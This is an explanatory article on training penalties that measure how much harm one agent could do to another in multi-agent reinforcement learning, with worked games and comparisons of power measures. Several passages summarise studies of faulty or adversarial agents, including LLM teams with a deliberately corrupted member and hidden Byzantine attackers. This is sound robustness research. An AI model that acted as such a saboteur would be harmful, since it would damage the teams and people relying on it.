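# Counterfactual measures of the harm one agent could do to another, used as training penalties

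## Harm an agent does and harm it could do

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each one's gains depend partly on how the others act. A designer can estimate how much an agent would lose if another turned against it, and subtract that amount from the reward the agent learns from. Agents trained this way tend to arrange their work so that they rely less on one another's good behaviour. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) presents the best-developed version of the idea, and *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends it to the messages that agents send one another.

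Li and Dennis use the example of a production team to introduce the problem. A group of agents turns raw material into finished goods through a series of actions. Each agent can carry out the whole series alone, or the agents can form an assembly line. The line produces more because its members specialise and work in batches. It also makes every agent a single point of failure, so a change in any one agent's behaviour halts the whole system.

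Suppose three agents share the reward for their total output. Working alone, they make 2 units an hour each, or 6 in total, and working together on a production line they make 9. If one agent stops for an hour, the team loses 2 units when everyone works alone and all 9 on the line. Training on output alone favours the line, which makes more on average even if one agent often stops. If that agent stops in a fraction q of the hours, the line averages 9(1 − q) units an hour and the separate workers average 6 − 2q, so the line makes more as long as q is below 3/7. Average output is therefore a poor guide to how much the team could lose if one member stopped.

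### The game and its vocabulary

Li and Dennis model such settings as a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent, a transition function, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor. On the assembly line, a state would record where each piece of material lies and what each agent is holding. At every timestep each agent picks an action, and together these form the joint action a. The transition function T(s′ | a, s) gives the probability that joint action a moves the environment from state s to state s′, and R_i(s, a) is the reward that agent i receives. Li and Dennis assume that time and the number of actions are finite and that every agent sees the true state. In their theory each agent can have its own reward, but in their main experiments the whole team shares one.

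A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, Σ γᵗ r_t, where the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The value function V_i(s) is agent i's expected return from state s onward when events are on-policy, meaning that every agent follows its current policy. The ego agent, i, is the agent whose possible loss is being measured, and any other agent is a co-player, j. A deviation is an action by a co-player that its current policy would not have chosen.

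A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected return while the other agents keep their policies. Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others. The assembly line is an equilibrium because an agent that leaves its station loses its share of the output, as does everyone else. Separate work is also an equilibrium because one agent cannot form a line by itself.

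In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone, but there is no limit on how much a deviation could harm the others. A small game in course slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) illustrates this. Two agents each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If one agent then switches, the other loses 2 if both had chosen B but only 1 if both had chosen A, so the equilibrium with the higher payoff also leaves each agent open to more harm.

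### Three questions about harm

Harm by the agent at the second station of the line can mean three things. The first is the harm it did, for instance when a batch failed yesterday. This concerns a single past event and depends on what would have happened otherwise. The second is the harm its present policy will do. Estimating this requires a forecast of how the agent will behave as it is, including its occasional slips. The third is the harm it could do if it changed, which depends only on the actions open to it and not on its record or habits.

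The harm an agent does can differ widely from the harm it could do. An agent that has never dropped a part may work at the one station where a wrong move ruins the whole batch, while a clumsy agent at its own bench can spoil only its own work. The training penalty is based on the harm an agent could do, so it depends on the agent's position among the others, and a reliable agent in a critical position still receives the full penalty.

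Even a long run of observed behaviour may not be enough to infer how much harm an agent could do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves this for a setting in which a team plans a joint action at each step, and a fixed but unknown subset of its members can look at the plan and replace their own part of it. The learner sees the plan, the reward and the next state, but never the replacement, and no algorithm can certify the worst case from these observations alone. Sun and Wang define the response gap as the difference between the return a policy earns against the behaviour it actually meets and the return it would earn against the worst behaviour available. They then construct two one-step problems that generate identical observations. In both, the returns a learner actually receives can match the best worst-case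 guarantee, but in at least one, its worst-case return falls short of that guarantee by a total that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The proof depends on hidden actions and on attackers who can behave mildly while the learner is watching. Li and Dennis have an easier task because they train in a simulator that they can reset to an earlier state. This lets them try the action that the co-player did not take and estimate its consequences. Outside a simulator, a designer who has only logs of good behaviour is in a position much closer to that of Sun and Wang's learner.

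### Counterfactual and adversarial

Possible harm is counterfactual because it compares what happens when the co-player follows its policy with what would happen if, from the same state, it took a different action while all other agents kept their policies. Li and Dennis let the co-player deviate for a single timestep before returning to its usual policy, and they call the ego agent's expected loss one-step adversarial power.

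The adversarial action is whichever of the co-player's available actions leaves the ego agent with the lowest expected return. The co-player need not intend that result, or even represent the ego agent. Piazza and colleagues similarly count a message as misaligned if it worsens the recipient's performance, whether or not anyone meant it to.

Li and Dennis argue that planning for the worst action makes sense even if nobody intends it, because deviations have several causes, which researchers usually treat as separate problems. An agent can fail, an attacker can take it over, or its incentives can change. On the assembly line, a gripper may jam, an intruder may send false commands, or an owner may start to reward one agent for its own piece count instead of the team's output. The batch is lost in each case. A measure based on the worst action covers all of these causes, because the ego agent's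 expected loss cannot exceed it, whatever single action the co-player takes in that state and for whatever reason.

The ego agent may also be unable to tell a mistake from sabotage. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) study groups of large language models that exchange answers to a question. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which behave arbitrarily. They class both as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that keep running but are unreliable, and assume that the reliable agents cannot tell which kind they face. A defence that first had to identify the motive would be of little use in that setting.

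An agent can do serious harm just by failing. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used language models to test a setup close to the assembly line. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions to make it introduce hard-to-spot errors or by inserting errors into its messages. Teams that passed work in one direction down a chain lost 23.7% of their performance. Teams whose members all talked to one another lost 10.5%, and teams with a supervising agent above the others lost 5.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute the supervised teams' advantage to the supervisor, which sees several versions of the same answer and has a chance to discard the bad one.

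These figures come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. They also cover only two systems of each type, so some of the difference may come from the particular systems rather than their structure. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect from the assembly line.

The same experiments provide an objection to worst-case reasoning. Some of the inserted errors did no damage, and in one debating system they raised performance on a text-evaluation task by as much as 12.1%. Ordinary faults are rarely the worst possible, so a designer who expects only ordinary faults but trains agents against the worst action may lose a good deal of output guarding against an event that never happens. If the designer has reliable fault rates and expects no attacker, expected loss is the better guide. But attackers choose their actions, and fault rates can't predict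 a change in incentives. When either is a concern, an upper bound on the loss is useful, as long as it isn't treated as a forecast.

### Penalties, limits and tests

The power penalty is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that discourages some property of the solution without forbidding it. It multiplies one-step adversarial power by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward. Agents may still learn to depend on one another where the gain in reward is large enough. A hard constraint instead sets a limit that no acceptable solution may exceed, however much reward exceeding it would bring.

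The two can lead to different arrangements, as the production team example shows. In an added third option, two agents form a short line that makes 5 units an hour while the third agent makes 2 alone. For simplicity, the penalty here is λ times the largest loss that any one agent could cause by stopping for an hour.

| Arrangement | Output per hour | Largest loss from one agent | Output minus penalty |
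|---|---|---|---|
| All three alone | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2λ |
| Two on a line, one alone | 7 | 5 | 7 − 5λ |
| All three on a line | 9 | 9 | 9 − 9λ |

The full line scores highest if λ is below 3/7, and separate work does if λ is above 3/7. The mixed arrangement never scores highest, because it beats separate work only if λ is below 1/3 and beats the full line only if λ is above 1/2. But a designer who could tolerate a loss of up to 5 units, and made that limit a constraint, would get the mixed arrangement, because it has the higher output of the two that qualify.

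Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this point about deep learning in general. A penalty weight sets a rate of exchange between two quantities and leaves the final level of each to training, and some good compromises lie beyond the reach of every fixed weight. In one of their examples a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none landed on the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training, according to whether the model currently meets the constraint, landed on it for 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid. (They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight.)

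They advise using penalties for soft preferences, especially where no clear threshold exists, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. By that standard, a regulariser suits a team that would like to be less fragile and will give up some reward for it, which is the case Li and Dennis have in mind when they describe a trade-off between reward and robustness. It is much less suitable for a plant where one wrong move could injure people. Even a constraint is not a complete safeguard, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that satisfies it on the training data may violate it on new data.

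A designer might also train a team for output alone and check afterwards how it copes with disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with more than 82,000 experiments on tasks that included robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. They trained teams without disturbances and then tested them under 13 kinds, including noisy observations and agents that took random or deliberately harmful actions. The teams that cooperated best also tended to hold up best under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also didn't reliably carry over to another. For example, a team that withstood noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations became unreliable.

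Such a test measures finished policies without changing them. If the full assembly line does badly, the designer learns that it is fragile but still has to find a way to train the agents to do something else. The penalty acts while the agents are still learning whether to form the line, but it requires estimating the possible loss throughout training, in states that the agents may seldom visit.

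## Choosing a measure of possible harm

The measure a penalty is based on determines which arrangements the agents will avoid. Li and Dennis chose one-step adversarial power because they wanted a definition of power that a learning algorithm could optimise. They do not claim that it is the best or most general definition.

### The formula

Suppose the agents are in state s and each follows its part of the joint policy π. The one-step adversarial power of co-player j over ego agent i is then

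power(i, j | s, π) = E[r + γV_i(s′)] − min over a_j in A_j of E[r(a_j) + γV_i(s′(a_j))]

The first expectation is the ego agent's on-policy return, split into the reward r from this timestep and the discounted value of the next state, s′. (Li and Dennis leave the discount factor γ out of their definition but include it in their algorithms.)

In the second expectation, co-player j instead takes an action a_j from its available actions A_j, which changes the reward to r(a_j) and the next state to s′(a_j). The same value function V_i applies afterwards, because j returns to its policy. The minimum selects the adversarial action. Searching single actions is enough, because the expected result of a random mixture is an average of its actions' results and can't be lower than the lowest of them.

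The measure counts all the consequences of a one-step deviation until the end of the run. Suppose the production line from the earlier example has four hours left to run, at 9 units an hour and without discounting. The on-policy return is 36. If one agent stops for an hour, the team makes 27. If the agent instead jams a machine, and clearing it takes the next two hours, the team makes only 9 units, all in the last hour. Jamming is the worst action, so the agent's power is 36 − 9 = 27, three times the 9 units lost when it idles for an hour.

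Power is never negative, because the on-policy return is an average over j's actions, weighted by how often its policy picks each one, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Power is zero when everything j does under its current policy gives i the lowest return that j could cause. This happens when j's choice makes no difference to i, but also when j already takes only the actions that are worst for i.

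### When every action is equally bad

Li and Dennis illustrate the case of zero power with a small game. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3, −10 | 3, −9 | 3, −8 |
| **Y** | 2, −10 | 2, −9 | 2, −8 |
| **Z** | 1, −10 | 1, −9 | 1, −8 |

Player 2 does badly everywhere in this table. If it plays Z, it gets −8 whichever row player 1 picks. The on-policy return and the minimum over player 1's actions are therefore both −8, and their difference is zero. The same holds in the other two columns, so player 1 has no power over player 2. Li and Dennis defend this result by arguing that power is relative. They say that a loss that follows from every available action is inevitable, and that no choice by player 1 is responsible for it. They compare the difficulty of defining power to that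 of defining blame.

The result depends on player 1 having no action that is better for player 2. Suppose player 1 had a fourth action, W, that gave player 2 a payoff of 0 in every column, and player 2 plays Z. If player 1's policy is W, its power is 0 − (−8) = 8. If its policy is X, its power is −8 − (−8) = 0, even though it could spare player 2 the whole loss by playing W. The possible outcomes are the same in both cases, and only the baseline differs. So measured power depends on how well a co-player behaves now as well as on the worst it could do.

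### Choices inside the formula

Li and Dennis use the current policy as the baseline. This is practical because training already produces an estimate of V_i and nobody has to define normal or proper conduct. But a co-player's measured power falls as its ordinary behaviour gets worse, and agents could exploit this.

A best-case baseline would compare the co-player's most helpful action with its most harmful one. In the game with W, this gives player 1 a power of 8 under either policy. The drawback is that this baseline treats withholding a benefit as equivalent to inflicting a loss. A passer-by who could give someone 100 dollars, but does not intend to, would have as much power over that person as a thief who could take 100 dollars.

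Measuring from inaction avoids that problem but requires an action that counts as doing nothing. This works well for a stranger, whose inaction leaves the ego agent as it was. It works badly on the production line, where stopping makes the team lose 9 units, because an agent that stops is counted as causing no loss if stopping is the baseline.

The set of allowed deviations, A_j, contains every action the co-player could take, however unlikely. A designer who knows how a machine can fail might include only the actions that a fault could produce. Shrinking the set can lower measured power but never raise it, so leaving out a real danger can make the team look safer than it is. Leaving out an action that the designer has physically blocked doesn't cause this error, because the co-player can't take it.

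In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) use promises to shrink the set of actions people must plan for. They describe an AI system, which they call a robot, whose objective is to increase the power of the people around it. In the robot's model, people plan for the worst action it has not committed itself to avoid. Each binding commitment rules out some actions, so the worst remaining one is no worse for people and may be better, which lets them plan more boldly. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

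Limiting the deviation to one step can miss harm that takes two. Suppose an agent can stop a production line by jamming a machine, but only after it has switched off a guard. If it switches off the guard and then returns to its normal policy, nothing happens, so its one-step power is zero. If it can deviate for two steps, it can stop the line. Its one-step power would be high in the state where the guard is already off, but well-behaved agents seldom enter that state. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work, and the number of sequences to search grows quickly with length. An agent with six actions has 6 possible deviations of one step, 36 of two steps and 7,776 of five.

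The formula also measures the power of only one co-player at a time. Suppose two agents each keep a spare of the same part, and the line stops only if neither can supply it. Each has zero power because the other covers for it, yet together they can make the team lose everything. Checking every possible group would reveal their joint power, but 10 co-players form 1,023 groups.

Finally, the designer has to decide whose return counts. When a team shares one reward, any loss of return affects every member. When rewards differ, the same action can hurt one agent and help another, and summing returns over the group may hide the harm to one agent. The measure also misses any harm that the reward leaves out. If the reward counts only finished units, an action that injures a bystander without slowing production counts as having no power.

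### Adding up several co-players

An ego agent with several co-players has a separate power value for each, but the penalty requires a single number. Li and Dennis use the mean, (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j power(i, j | s, π), where N is the number of agents, and leave open which aggregate is best. Their Coin Division game shows that this choice matters.

In this game a divider, P0, distributes five coins among six bins. One bin belongs to nobody, one to P0 alone, one to P0 and P1, one to P0 and P2, one to P1 and P2, and one to all three accepters. The members of each bin accept or reject its contents. If all accept, each member receives the number of coins in the bin times the number of members. If anyone rejects, the coins are destroyed. The accepters accept 90% of the time.

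A coin in the divider's own bin is therefore worth 1 to it. A coin in a bin shared with one partner is worth 2 if the partner accepts, and 1.8 on average. The divider could put all five coins in the bin it shares with P1, or put three there and two in the bin it shares with P2.

| | Five coins with P1 | Three with P1, two with P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Divider's expected return | 9 | 9 |
| Power of P1 | 9 | 5.4 |
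| Power of P2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Power of P3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean power | 3 | 3 |
| Total power | 9 | 9 |
| Largest power | 9 | 5.4 |

In the first division, P1 can reduce the divider's expected return from 9 to 0. In the second, P1 can destroy coins worth 5.4 on average and P2 can destroy coins worth 3.6. The mean is 3 in both cases, because each shared coin adds 1.8 to the harm that one partner or the other can do. A penalty on the mean therefore gives the divider a reason to share fewer coins, but no reason to spread the shared coins between partners. If the partners' refusals are independent, spreading the coins lowers the chance that the divider ends up with nothing from 10% in the first division to 1% in the second.

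A designer who cares only about expected loss has some reason to use the mean, but the total would be better. If each co-player is equally likely to turn hostile, and only one does so at a time, the expected loss is proportional to the total of their powers. That total is the same for both divisions, so the designer should be indifferent between them. The mean, however, also depends on how many harmless agents are present. P3 shares no bin with the divider but still counts in the denominator. Without P3 the mean would be 4.5, and with nine more agents like P3 it would be 0.75, although the divider's position would be the same in every case. The same penalty weight would therefore have less effect as the team grew.

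A penalty on the largest power favours the 3–2 division at any positive weight, since the expected returns are equal. This fits the original worry about single points of failure. But the penalty ignores everyone except the most powerful co-player, so the divider gains nothing by reducing its dependence on the second. The sum of squares is a compromise that discourages concentration while still counting every co-player. It is 81 for the first division and about 42 for the second. None of these aggregates protects the divider if P1 and P2 refuse together, in which case it loses 9 under either division.

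### Guaranteed value

Guaranteed value drops the limits on who may deviate and for how long. It is the most that the ego agent can secure whatever the others do:

max over π_i of min over π_−i of V_i(s)

where π_−i stands for the policies of all the other agents. In Coin Division the divider's guaranteed value is 5, because it can put every coin in its own bin. In the example of three workers with a shared reward, it is 2 units an hour, which is what one agent makes alone if the other two stop.

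Guaranteed value assumes worse behaviour from the co-players than one-step power does, since they can all turn hostile at once and stay hostile. But it also lets the ego agent choose the best policy for that situation instead of keeping its current one. For example, when the divider has put all five coins in P1's bin, a single refusal leaves the divider with nothing, although its guaranteed value at the start was 5. A designer who wants to know how badly the current policy could turn out should therefore hold that policy fixed and minimise over the co-players' policies.

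This also limits the use of guaranteed value in a penalty. Guaranteed value assumes that the ego agent does as well as it can, so in a game with a single decision it is the same for every policy, and subtracting it doesn't change how policies compare. It becomes useful when early choices affect what the agent can guarantee later. A worker who gives up their own bench to join the line can no longer count on 2 units an hour, and a penalty on entering states with low guaranteed value would apply to that choice. Where any co-player can lock the building, however, the guaranteed value is zero under every arrangement, so it can't help choose between them.

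In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives the example of a group project where your teammates could do anything from exactly what you want to exactly what you don't want. He regards both extremes as rare, since most people pursue goals that partly match yours. In a comment on the post, his mentor Alex Turner says he first considered defining an agent's power by assuming everyone else works against it, but decided that this wasn't quite right. Their definition instead holds the other players' strategies fixed and takes the best result the agent could achieve against them.

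### Gains, variation and influence

That definition, written POWER, measures an agent's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. To calculate it, one draws goals at random from a chosen distribution, finds the highest expected reward the agent could get for each goal given what the other agents do, and averages the results.

The main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, the players' POWER adds up to at least that amount, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium. The total can be higher when, for example, two beginners play chess. Each plays badly enough that the other could win by playing well, so both have the power to win, although only one can win the game. As they improve, these chances disappear.

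POWER gives some indication of possible harm in games where one player's gain is another's loss, but it can be misleading in a team with a shared reward. An agent that wants output can achieve 9 units an hour on the full production line, against 6 when everyone works alone, so its POWER for that goal is higher on the line. Its ability to stop the line doesn't affect the calculation, because POWER measures the best result the agent can achieve for its goal, and stopping the line gives the worst. That ability would count only if the distribution of goals included hostile ones, such as making output as low as possible.

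*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an informal post that its author describes as unreviewed, measures each player's effect on a chosen outcome, such as one player's reward. A player's IMPACT is how much the expected outcome changes when we learn the player's action, given that we already know the information the player acted on. If everyone flips a coin and the outcome is the number of heads, a player whose coin lands heads has an IMPACT one higher than a player whose coin lands tails. If everyone wins when the number of heads is odd, learning how any one coin landed doesn't change the chance of winning, even though turning over that coin afterwards would reverse the result. The post also proves that the variances of the players' IMPACTs can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome.

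IMPACT is a poor basis for a penalty on possible harm because it measures only variation that actually occurs. If an agent's observations fully determine its action, its IMPACT is zero, so a perfectly reliable worker at the critical station would score zero even though it could halt production. In a comment, Turner asks how IMPACT relates to the Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join a group. The author suspects a close analogy but doesn't prove one.

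An older measure looks at what agents do to one another's actions and leaves returns out altogether. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a reward, because they wanted agents to coordinate. For agent k's influence on agent j, they compute

D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ p(a_j | ã_k, s_j) p(ã_k | s_j) ]

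The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's actions given what j can see, s_j, and k's actual action, a_k. The second averages those probabilities over the actions ã_k that k might have taken. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution differs from the second. Averaged over many situations, this influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

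Agents that received this influence reward collected more apples as a group in two games where selfish play hurts everyone. In one run, the agent with the reward moved only when going after an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple the neighbour could not see.

Influence and harm can each occur without the other. If one worker's signal tells another which of two equally good benches to use, and each signal is equally likely, the first worker's influence is one bit but its power is zero. If a worker jams a machine and the others carry on with the same movements, its influence is zero although output has stopped. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages are safe in this respect because a listener trained on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. But a listener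 that has learned to trust a speaker can still lose by believing one false message, and Piazza and colleagues penalise this kind of power.

### When the harmed party's goals are unknown

All the measures of lost return assume that someone can write down the ego agent's reward. For a person this is often impossible. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by counting the goals that a person could reach, without guessing which one the person has. In the 2025 paper a goal is a set of states, and V(g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g, given how people tend to act and what the robot's policy is. The person's power, in bits, is

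W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. Setting ζ above 1 favours goals the person can reach reliably. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

This measure takes the robot's actual policy as given. The worst-case reasoning described earlier affects only how people plan. So a person can score highly while depending on a robot that could take everything away, as long as its policy is not to do so. To measure possible harm, a designer could put W in place of the return in Li and Dennis's formula and compute how many bits the robot's worst action would remove. Suppose someone in a workshop can make any of four products, which amounts to 2 bits, and the robot could lock away the tools for three of them. The possible loss is 2 bits. If the robot could prevent only one product, the loss would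 be about 0.4 bits, even if that was the only product the person wanted, because W is computed without knowing the person's goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from explicit axioms and discount goals that take longer to reach. They add up individual power in a way that gives most weight to the people who have least of it:

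P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξI_h)

where I_h is person h's power in bits and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is about −0.09, although the average is still 2 bits. Raising ξ protects a person's last bit more strongly. At ξ = 2, no gain by three others who start with 1 bit each can make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0. An average of co-players' powers would need a similar correction if it were to discourage concentration.

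The 2026 paper also suggests ways to address two gaps in the one-step measure. The first, in a footnote, is to compute the collective power of groups from the goals their members could reach together. The second is to have the system assume a small chance that it will turn into an agent that acts at random or minimises human power, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. Both are proposals, as the paper is theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and the power people have over one another to later work.

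### Matching the measure to the purpose

The choice depends on what the designer wants to prevent and on what information is available.

| Purpose | Measure | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any one co-player from becoming a single point of failure | Largest one-step adversarial power | Known rewards and a way to estimate the result of other actions |
| Reduce expected loss when any co-player is equally likely to turn | Total one-step adversarial power | The same |
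| Secure a minimum against lasting or joint attacks | Guaranteed value | A solution to the worst-case game |
| Encourage coordination | Social influence | A model of how agents respond to one another |
| Trace variation in past results to particular agents | IMPACT | The probabilities of actions and outcomes |
| Study competition for resources | POWER | The others' strategies and a distribution of goals |
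| Protect people whose goals are unknown | Possible loss of human power | A set of possible goals and a model of human behaviour |

A designer can use different measures for training and testing. One-step power takes little enough computation to calculate many times during training, while a search over groups and longer deviations may be practical only once the policies are finished. In the example of the two agents with spare parts, a measure of one-step power would detect no problem during training, but a final test in which both agents fail together would show the danger.

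## Writing the penalty and working out what it rewards

Once the designer has chosen a measure, the penalty itself is short. For an ego agent i that starts from state s, Li and Dennis set the objective

U_i(π | s) = U_i^task(π | s) − λ Σ_t power(i, j | s_t, π)

The first term is the expected task return from s onward. The second sums co-player j's power over i across every state s_t the agents visit from s onward when they all follow policy π. If there are several co-players, the mean of their powers replaces j's. Power has the same units as the reward, so λ has no units, and doubling every reward would not change what the agents prefer.

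The correct sign in front of λ depends on whether power is defined as a negative or a positive quantity. Li and Dennis use a plus because their power reward is already negative. Piazza and colleagues also use a plus and describe the effect as a penalty, but they define power as a positive difference. Implementing their formula as printed would reward agents for making themselves vulnerable to harm from one another.

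### The weight in a one-step game

In a game with a single decision, the sum has only one term. With "worst-case" standing for the expected return under the co-player's adversarial action, the objective becomes

on-policy − λ(on-policy − worst-case) = (1 − λ) × on-policy + λ × worst-case

For λ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the on-policy return and the worst-case return. Only the on-policy return counts at λ = 0, and only the worst case counts at λ = 1, where the best policy against a single co-player secures the guaranteed value. For values in between, the agent ranks its options as if the co-player attacked with probability λ and otherwise followed its own policy.

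The same form determines when the agent will accept a lower on-policy return for protection. Suppose a safer option lowers the on-policy return by c and raises the worst-case return by g. The agent prefers it when λg > (1 − λ)c, or equivalently when λ > c/(c + g).

Li and Dennis illustrate the trade-off with the Attack-Defense game. The game is the same for both players, so the table shows only one player's payoffs.

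| Player's own action | Co-player plays X | Co-player plays Y | Co-player plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z is the attack and Y is the defence. If both players choose X, each gets 3, but either could cut the other's payoff to 0 by switching to Z. A player who chooses Y gets 2 whatever the other player does. If the co-player chooses X, the agent scores 3 − 3λ for X and 2 for Y, so it defends itself when λ is above 1/3. The rule gives the same threshold, since the defence lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its worst-case payoff by 2.

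An attacker always gets 0 in this game, so a player that maximizes its own payoff never attacks. Based on incentives alone, nobody would have a reason to choose Y. The penalty adds one, because a fault or an intruder could still produce Z.

A larger version offers several degrees of protection. Each player has six actions, A to F, and F is the attack. If the co-player normally plays A, the row player's options look like this.

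| Action | On-policy return | Return under attack | Score | Preferred when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 3 − 5λ | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 2 − 1.25λ | 0.4 to 2/3 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 2/3 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | above 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Each step from A to E lowers the on-policy return by another 0.5 but adds less protection than the step before. The step from A to B raises the return under attack by 2, the step from B to C by 0.75, and the step from C to D by only 0.25. The agent therefore takes each further step only at a larger λ.

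Moving from D to E adds no safety. E returns 1 in every case where D returns 1.5, and both return 1 under attack, so E is never better than D. Yet the agent prefers E when λ is above 1, because 1 − λ in the rewritten objective is then negative and a higher on-policy return counts against the agent. Among options with the same worst case, it therefore picks the one with the lowest ordinary return. This is the simplest way the penalty can lead to self-sabotage.

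A designer should therefore keep λ at or below 1 if the penalty averages the co-players' powers, and at or below 1/n if it sums the powers of n co-players. Summing gives the on-policy return a weight of 1 − nλ, which is negative for any larger λ. With ten co-players, the limit is 0.1.

### Choosing a value below the limit

Game theorists have used a similar weight as a probability. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, models an opponent that minimises the player's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays its own best response. He considers a pure worst-case policy far too conservative, but suggests a larger ε in fields such as driving or national security, where misjudging an opponent can kill people.

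One of Ganzfried's examples is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. A driver who swerves loses 1 if the other goes straight, and each loses 10 if they crash. In the ordinary mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Ganzfried finds that this remains a good policy for the first driver when the weight ε is up to 0.1. Above that, the driver should always swerve, which is also the pure worst-case policy. When the possible loss is large compared with the loss from avoiding it, a small weight is enough to produce complete caution.

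Restricted Nash response, an older method for poker, uses a parameter p that weights the expected opponent rather than the worst case. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, a 2014 paper, describes p as the player's confidence in a model of the opponent. With probability p the opponent plays according to the model, and otherwise it plays its best response to the player. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that best response is also the worst case for the player, so 1 − p corresponds to λ.

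The protection that a given weight provides depends on the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) compares the extra winnings from exploiting a modelled opponent with the player's exposure, which is the loss an ideal adversary could inflict in return. Against an opponent that called bets too often, a player could get 46% of the maximum gain with 6% of the maximum exposure. Against an opponent with only mild faults, almost no gain was available within the permitted exposure. The paper concludes that the player has to find the right setting from data.

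Since ordinary faults are rarely the worst possible, setting λ to a machine's fault rate overstates the expected loss.

### Repeated counting in longer games

In a longer game, the penalty sums the co-player's power over every step, so it can count the same possible loss several times. Suppose a job pays 20 on completion, and in each of the five steps before that, one wrong move by the co-player would ruin it, with no time left to start again. The co-player's power is 20 at each of those steps, for a total of 100. At λ = 0.25 the penalty is 25, so the job scores 20 − 25 = −5. The agent does better not to pursue it, even if the co-player has never ruined a job and could ruin this one only once.

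This follows from the formula and is not one of Li and Dennis's findings. In general, a reward that stays exposed for k steps contributes 1 − kλ times its value to the objective. At λ = 0.25, four steps of exposure reduce that contribution to zero. An actual 25% chance of attack at each step would be less discouraging, because the job would survive all five steps about 24% of the time and still be worth about 4.7 on average.

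Discounting doesn't remove the effect. A distant reward adds less to the co-player's power at an early step, but the agent also discounts the penalty for that step less. If the agent discounts penalties in the same way as rewards, these differences cancel and each exposed step adds the same amount to the total discounted penalty.

Figures from one of Li and Dennis's simulated kitchens are consistent with repeated counting. A team they trained on task reward alone had a task return of 104.9, while the power over one of its agents added up to 217.1. When no reward is negative, a single deviation can't destroy more than the return still to come, so this total suggests that the sum includes the same rewards more than once. Differences in discounting may account for part of the gap.

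The penalty depends heavily on what the agent can do after a deviation. If the agent could start the job again and still earn 16, the co-player's power would be 4 at each step instead of 20. The total penalty would fall to 5, and the job would score 15.

Payment in instalments also reduces the penalty. Suppose a job pays 20 after four exposed steps. At λ = 0.25 the penalty is 20 and the score is zero. If the job instead pays 5 at the end of each step, and a wrong move would stop all the remaining payments, the powers are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The penalty is then 12.5 and the score is 7.5. If a wrong move would stop only the current payment, the score is 15. The penalty therefore gives agents a reason to finish work quickly and secure results along the way, even when the total output is the same.

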